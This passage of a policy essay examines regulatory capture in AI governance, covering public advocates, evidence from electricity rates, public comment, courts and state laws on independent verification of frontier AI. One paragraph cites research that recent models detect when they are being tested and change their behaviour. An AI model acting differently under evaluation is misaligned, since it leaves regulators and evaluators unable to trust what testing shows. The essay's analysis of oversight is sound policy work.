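A government can also appoint someone to represent the public. *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (Schwarcz, 2014) uses evidence from insurance regulation to examine how to correct the imbalance between organised companies and scattered consumers. The chapter distinguishes two kinds of programme. In "proxy advocacy", an independent government office, or public advocate, represents the public in designated proceedings. Tripartite programmes instead strengthen outside groups, for example by requiring a regulator to have a consumer panel or by reimbursing groups' costs of taking part. Wei and colleagues favour consumer empowerment for AI as well.

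A common complaint about such representatives is that nobody elected them. PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010) raised this objection during a debate over a proposed consumer council for the insurance industry, and also asked who set consumer advocates' agenda and whether "the consumer" would include small businesses. Public advocates partly meet the objection because elected officials usually appoint them, but those officials can also appoint someone weak or abolish the office. According to Stein's *Perilous Proxies*, American states still use public advocates, while the ones created in the 1970s to police federal agencies did not last long.

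### Evidence from electricity prices

Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have created public advocates for utility customers. A typical office had 10 to 15 staff in 2009 and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. It can see everything a utility files in a price case, present its own evidence and witnesses, and appeal to the state courts. These powers are close to Ayres and Braithwaite's three rights.

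Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, analysed all 1,349 major reviews of American electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed utilities a return on shareholders' equity that was 0.45 percentage points lower, against an average of 13.5 percent. For an average utility in 2007, this reduced annual operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 percent, and a household's annual bill by about $6. Rate reviews were also 14 percentage points less likely, apparently because utilities put off requests that an advocate would contest.

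A 2006 Illinois case shows how an advocate can have this effect. Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 percent. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a substantially lower figure. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, which was less than its own staff had recommended.

The 0.45-point association may not be causal, because states did not adopt advocates at random. Adopters tended to have steeper increases in fuel costs and narrow Democratic majorities, and public anger about bills could have led to both an advocate and tougher commissioners. Fremeth and colleagues controlled for permanent differences between states, but this does not account for changes in political mood. They therefore also used the presence of a state ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. This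 method gave a larger estimate of 0.83 points. Its weakness is that they chose ombudsmen as a likely sign of pro-consumer feeling, which could influence commissioners directly. They say they may not have isolated the advocates' effect.

A lower return also does not prove that the public as a whole gained, because an advocate may help the people it represents while leaving others worse off. Households in states with advocates saved about another $42 a year because businesses paid a larger share of the costs, although that estimate relies on only three states that adopted advocates during the years it covers.

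Electricity prices are much easier to contest than AI risk. A rate case produces a specific figure, the utility has to file its costs, and an advocate can hire an economist to recalculate the return. The commission must then justify its decision from the evidence or risk having a court overturn it. Fremeth and colleagues doubt that the effect would carry over to Britain, where regulators have weaker duties to give reasons. An advocate who thinks an AI system is too dangerous to release has no comparable formula, and the harm in dispute may never have happened before. People at risk from AI also get no regular reminder of the problem, as electricity customers do from their monthly bills.

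### Public representation in AI proposals

The EU's AI Act creates an advisory forum of civil society organisations, companies and academics to advise the European Commission and a board of member states. The forum does little to provide the three rights, because the Act gives its members no general access to what developers tell the AI Office, no part in the office's dealings with a particular developer and no power to enforce the rules.

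The Act goes further on standing, adding itself to the list of EU laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits. Such an organisation could sue when a regulator had not acted, which is the threat tripartism relies on, but it would have to build its case without the regulator's files.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offered the US Congress a draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Its key policies include permits, hardware monitoring, a dedicated government office, emergency powers and civil liability reform. Most of these strengthen the government. Liability law lets private parties sue, but a claim for damages usually follows an injury, whereas a group with tripartite standing could sue as soon as a developer skipped a required test. In 2025, the Center followed this draft with a Responsible AI Act, which would set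 testing requirements for advanced systems.

A public advocate would fit naturally into a permit system, because a permit application resembles a rate case in which a company files and a regulator decides. If the law also required the permitting office to give reasons, an advocate could demand the file, call independent experts and appeal. An advocate would also be most useful there, since incumbents would most like to capture control over who may build AI systems.

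Full access to information is the hardest of the three rights to transfer to AI. Test results may reveal how to make a model help with a weapon, and a security file may help a thief steal the model. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the group to see what the regulator sees, but no large membership organisation could keep such material secret. A public advocate with a security clearance could read it. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can already appoint cleared outsiders to argue for privacy and civil liberties in secret cases. But contestable guardianship works only if ordinary members can find out what their representative agreed to, and secrecy would make it hard for them or anyone else outside to detect an advocate who was too lenient with developers.

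Splitting the file into public and confidential parts would ease the conflict. A regulator can usually publish whether a developer ran a required test, whether the system passed, what the developer promised to fix and whether it did so, without publishing the dangerous details. The public part would contain most of what a public interest group needs to notice that a regulator has let a company off. The cleared advocate could check the rest and appeal if the published account was misleading.

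## Transparency, procedure and outside review

Publishing what a regulator and a company agreed helps the public only if somebody can use the information to change the outcome. American law provides several ways to do this. An agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. It may also consult outside experts. A White House office reviews the costs and benefits of major rules, and opponents can challenge a rule in court. Any of these steps can expose a captured decision, but companies can also use them to delay or weaken a rule they dislike.

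### Public comment

Scholars disagree about whom the comment procedure strengthens. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators use procedure to control agencies, partly to stop officials from selling out to an outside group. Steven Croley's 2008 book of case studies reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, as Moss and Carpenter explain. Companies and legislators could keep track of an agency without formal notice, but journalists, public-interest lawyers and watchdog groups would struggle to, so Croley thinks the procedure gives weak groups a hearing and agencies some independence from legislators. The disagreement matters most when legislators themselves favour the industry, because procedure would then help them impose their preferences if McCubbins and his co-authors are right, but help the agency resist if Croley is.

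Public comments can expose provisions in a draft rule that favour industry. They are much less useful against corrosive capture that keeps an agency from proposing a rule at all, because there is no draft to comment on.

Companies can also overwhelm the procedure with technical material. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" for cases in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of what they submit. Even without such tactics, the work is slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that a recent change to one number in the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo hopes that AI will let outsiders search such records cheaply, though companies could use the same tools to make the records longer.

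Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, each of which had led to some government response. Removing short comments, duplicates and appended documents left 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited. On a hand-labelled sample, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on their format.

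In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

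Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to information capture. Their data don't fully support that conclusion. Wagner's concern is total volume, but the study compared comments of equal length and removed attachments, where a company might put its longest technical material. It also couldn't measure whether agencies acted on the comments, because many of the requests have not produced a regulation. The study does provide evidence against the simple picture of AI companies overwhelming officials with research papers. Companies that can get private meetings may not need to cite research in their public comments.

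### Independent experts and internal critics

Public comments do little about cultural capture, since the officials who read them may already see the issue as the industry does. Kwak's remedies include internal devil's advocates and academic boards that check an agency's data and methods. He also favours negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency invites competing interest groups to work out a draft rule together.

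In another chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar finds that the Department of Agriculture, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have stayed more independent of the industries they regulate than the federal firearms bureau has of gun dealers. He attributes this partly to the scientific expertise the three health regulators built up, which earned them public standing and made them harder to pressure, and to their alliances with a wide range of groups. Gun politics differs from food safety in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

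Companies can lobby over who sits on an expert review board, and the board's work adds months. An internal critic with no power is easy to ignore, but one who can delay a decision is another person for industry to persuade.

Outside reviewers are difficult to find in AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Miranda Bogen and others on how evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. Bogen and her co-authors warn of an intellectual "monoculture". A panel of AI specialists with no financial ties to developers could still think much as developers do. Kalkar and colleagues would add people who know the places where AI is used, such as disability advocates and experts in a particular industry.

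### Courts and cost-benefit review

Federal judges have lifetime tenure, so an industry has less to offer them than it can offer officials. They can also strike down a rule if the evidence or reasoning behind it is poor. Elizabeth Magill wants more judicial review for these reasons, but accepts that it normally comes after the agency has acted and only if someone with the right to sue does so. Judicial review works best against favours that the agency can't justify on paper, and a captured agency with good lawyers may be able to justify many of them.

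Companies can sue as well, and the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision helped them by ending courts' practice of deferring to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. A developer that objects to an AI rule can now ask a judge to decide independently whether the agency had the power to make it.

The threat of a lawsuit also affects what agencies write. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found, according to Tran and colleagues, that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments in order to build a record that will survive in court. An agency may discuss a public interest group's argument at length in the final document without adopting any of its proposal in the rule.

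The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, carries out cost-benefit review. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that any single industry would find OIRA hard to capture because it deals with the whole range of regulation. They want it to examine agencies' failures to act as well as their rules, which would make it one of the few checks aimed directly at corrosive capture. They also want agencies to review old rules, so that a company that won a favour would have to keep defending it.

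But a company that loses at the agency can try again at OIRA, where cost-benefit analysis may help its case. A developer can estimate what a safety test costs, but nobody has good data on how often an unprecedented AI disaster would happen, so a rule's benefits may look more speculative than its costs. Reviews of an agency's failure to act would have the same problem.

### One regulator or several

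Laffont and Martimort argue for dividing power among regulators to prevent collusion, but McCarty's point about scarce expertise is a reason for caution. Having several regulators may also give a company several chances to obstruct a rule, or let it play one regulator against another.

The United States faces this choice over AI because states have begun to legislate separately. A developer that won over the federal government would still have to deal with Illinois, but Illinois may struggle to hire people who understand the developer's systems. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, leans toward concentration. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would override some state AI laws and make CAISI the main licensor of IVOs. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove much of the courts' check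 on them.

Dividing the work by task would lose less expertise than having every regulator do all of it. One well-staffed body could test models while others decided on penalties. Everyone would still depend on the testers' honesty, so the testers would need outside checks.

### What the verification laws require

Three states have passed laws on outside verification of AI, and Congress is considering a fourth scheme. Only the Illinois law currently requires any developer to undergo outside verification.

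| Law | Must developers take part? | Who approves the verifier? | Access to the developer's material | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | No legal right | Verifier reports its methods to the agency and legislature; no duty to publish findings |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five verifiers | No legal right | Verifier sends data and an annual report to the department |
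| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, large developers, from 2028 | Nobody; the developer hires a competent auditor | Everything reasonably necessary (engrossed bill) | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report (engrossed bill) |
| FRONTIER Act, pending in the House | Yes, very large developers | Department of Commerce | Unredacted material | Commerce would write rules for handling reports |

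California's law lets private auditors earn a public designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until January 2028 to write the criteria and expressly allows developers not to hire an IVO. An IVO must be free of the developer's control but may charge it market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Working groups that help to write the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate", so industry has a more secure role in the process than they do.

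Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the statute, each IVO applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own measurements, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the standards as set by the state. A developer can use its verification as evidence if it is sued for injury or property damage, but not if the state's attorney general brings the case. This gives developers a reason to look for the least demanding of the five IVOs. However, the commissioner can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were at fault.

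Illinois is the only state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, defined these as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. It barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It let the auditor see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and could restrict note-taking.

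The main limitation is that the developer writes the safety framework it is audited against. The auditor reports on whether the developer has followed that framework and met the act's other duties, so a company that promises little in its framework could pass easily. The developer also makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and has to describe and justify them. Under the engrossed bill, it could redact even the copy it gave to the state.

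The FRONTIER Act would go further by having an IVO assess whether a developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). This is harder to judge than whether the developer kept its promises. Commerce would license the IVOs, and penalties under the bill would run to $1 million per violation per day. Very few companies would have to hire an IVO. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

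### Access by agreement and access by law

Government testers also differ in what they can demand. The UK AI Security Institute sees models before release because developers let it, and CAISI is in a similar position. The Secretary of Commerce created CAISI, and the June discussion draft would establish it in law (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). CAISI currently has no mandate to collect AI incident reports or enforce anything (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). Without a statute on testing, both bodies decide what to publish based on their own judgement and their promises to developers. If they embarrass a company, they may find it harder to get its next model.

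The AI Act gives the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, the legal power to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. Its officials must protect trade secrets, so they cannot publish everything they are allowed to see. Mehta notes that the Act largely excludes systems a company builds purely for its own use. This gap is significant because developers often use their most capable models internally first.

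An inspector with legal access to every file may still reach the wrong conclusion if a model behaves differently under testing. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that disclosure works well against ordinary secrecy, such as a company's refusal to reveal a formula, but less well when the model itself adapts its behaviour to the test.

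### Evidence that only the reviewer sees

Publicity can counter capture by changing what politicians and regulators feel safe doing. Dyck, Moss and Zingales found that American lawmakers in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after investigative journalists covered an issue. But journalists need evidence to report, and outside reviewers in AI may see evidence that they cannot publish.

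In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, an early test of outside review. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence, and that limits on information and time raise doubts about the quality of the methods and the strength of the findings.

Developers have reportedly put similar obstacles in the way of other outside evaluators, restricting what they could learn about a model and demanding results on very short deadlines. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the company may face limits on what it can report.

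When findings stay private, the public can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing wrong or was unable to report what it found. A developer may have sincere reasons for secrecy, but secrecy can also spare it embarrassment, so someone else needs the power to decide whether a redaction is justified.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body overseeing IVOs receive an IVO's full report. A regulator or court would also see it if the developer had to fix something. The public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes over access. An IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents.

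### When the government bends the regulator

Politicians can push a regulator away from the public interest for reasons of their own. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless industry caused it, but it may result in the same weak enforcement. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees changed how the American mine safety agency enforced its rules, beyond any influence from the industry. An administration could also use safety rules to punish a company it disliked, and rules designed only to limit industry influence would not prevent that.

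In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the President. Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to make it clear to voters who is responsible. After the ruling, Congress probably can't give a new AI commission the independence that older commissions had.

CAISI shows how quickly priorities can change without such protection. According to Mehta, the government refocused it in 2025 on standards and innovation and concentrated its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. The change may be defensible, but CAISI's attention shifted away from other dangers without any developer having to capture it.

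Private IVOs would put some distance between the evaluation and the President, but the government would still control their licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. That official would write the rules on conflicts of interest and set the grounds for an IVO to lose its licence. An administration friendly to AI companies could license lenient IVOs, and a hostile one could pressure the IVO assessing a company it wanted to hurt.

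One safeguard is to limit when the government may act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* approves of letting Commerce intervene only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit leaves less room for political interference, but also less room to act against lesser dangers. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic floated a draft bill in Congress with a similar trigger, set at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The resemblance doesn't establish capture, since a lawmaker worried about presidential power might choose the same threshold.

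Connecticut, by contrast, gave its commissioner wide discretion to remove an IVO whenever its continued participation "would not be in the public interest". That wording would cover an incompetent IVO, but also one whose findings had become inconvenient. Requiring the commissioner to publish reasons and allowing appeals would make it harder to remove an IVO for inconvenient findings.
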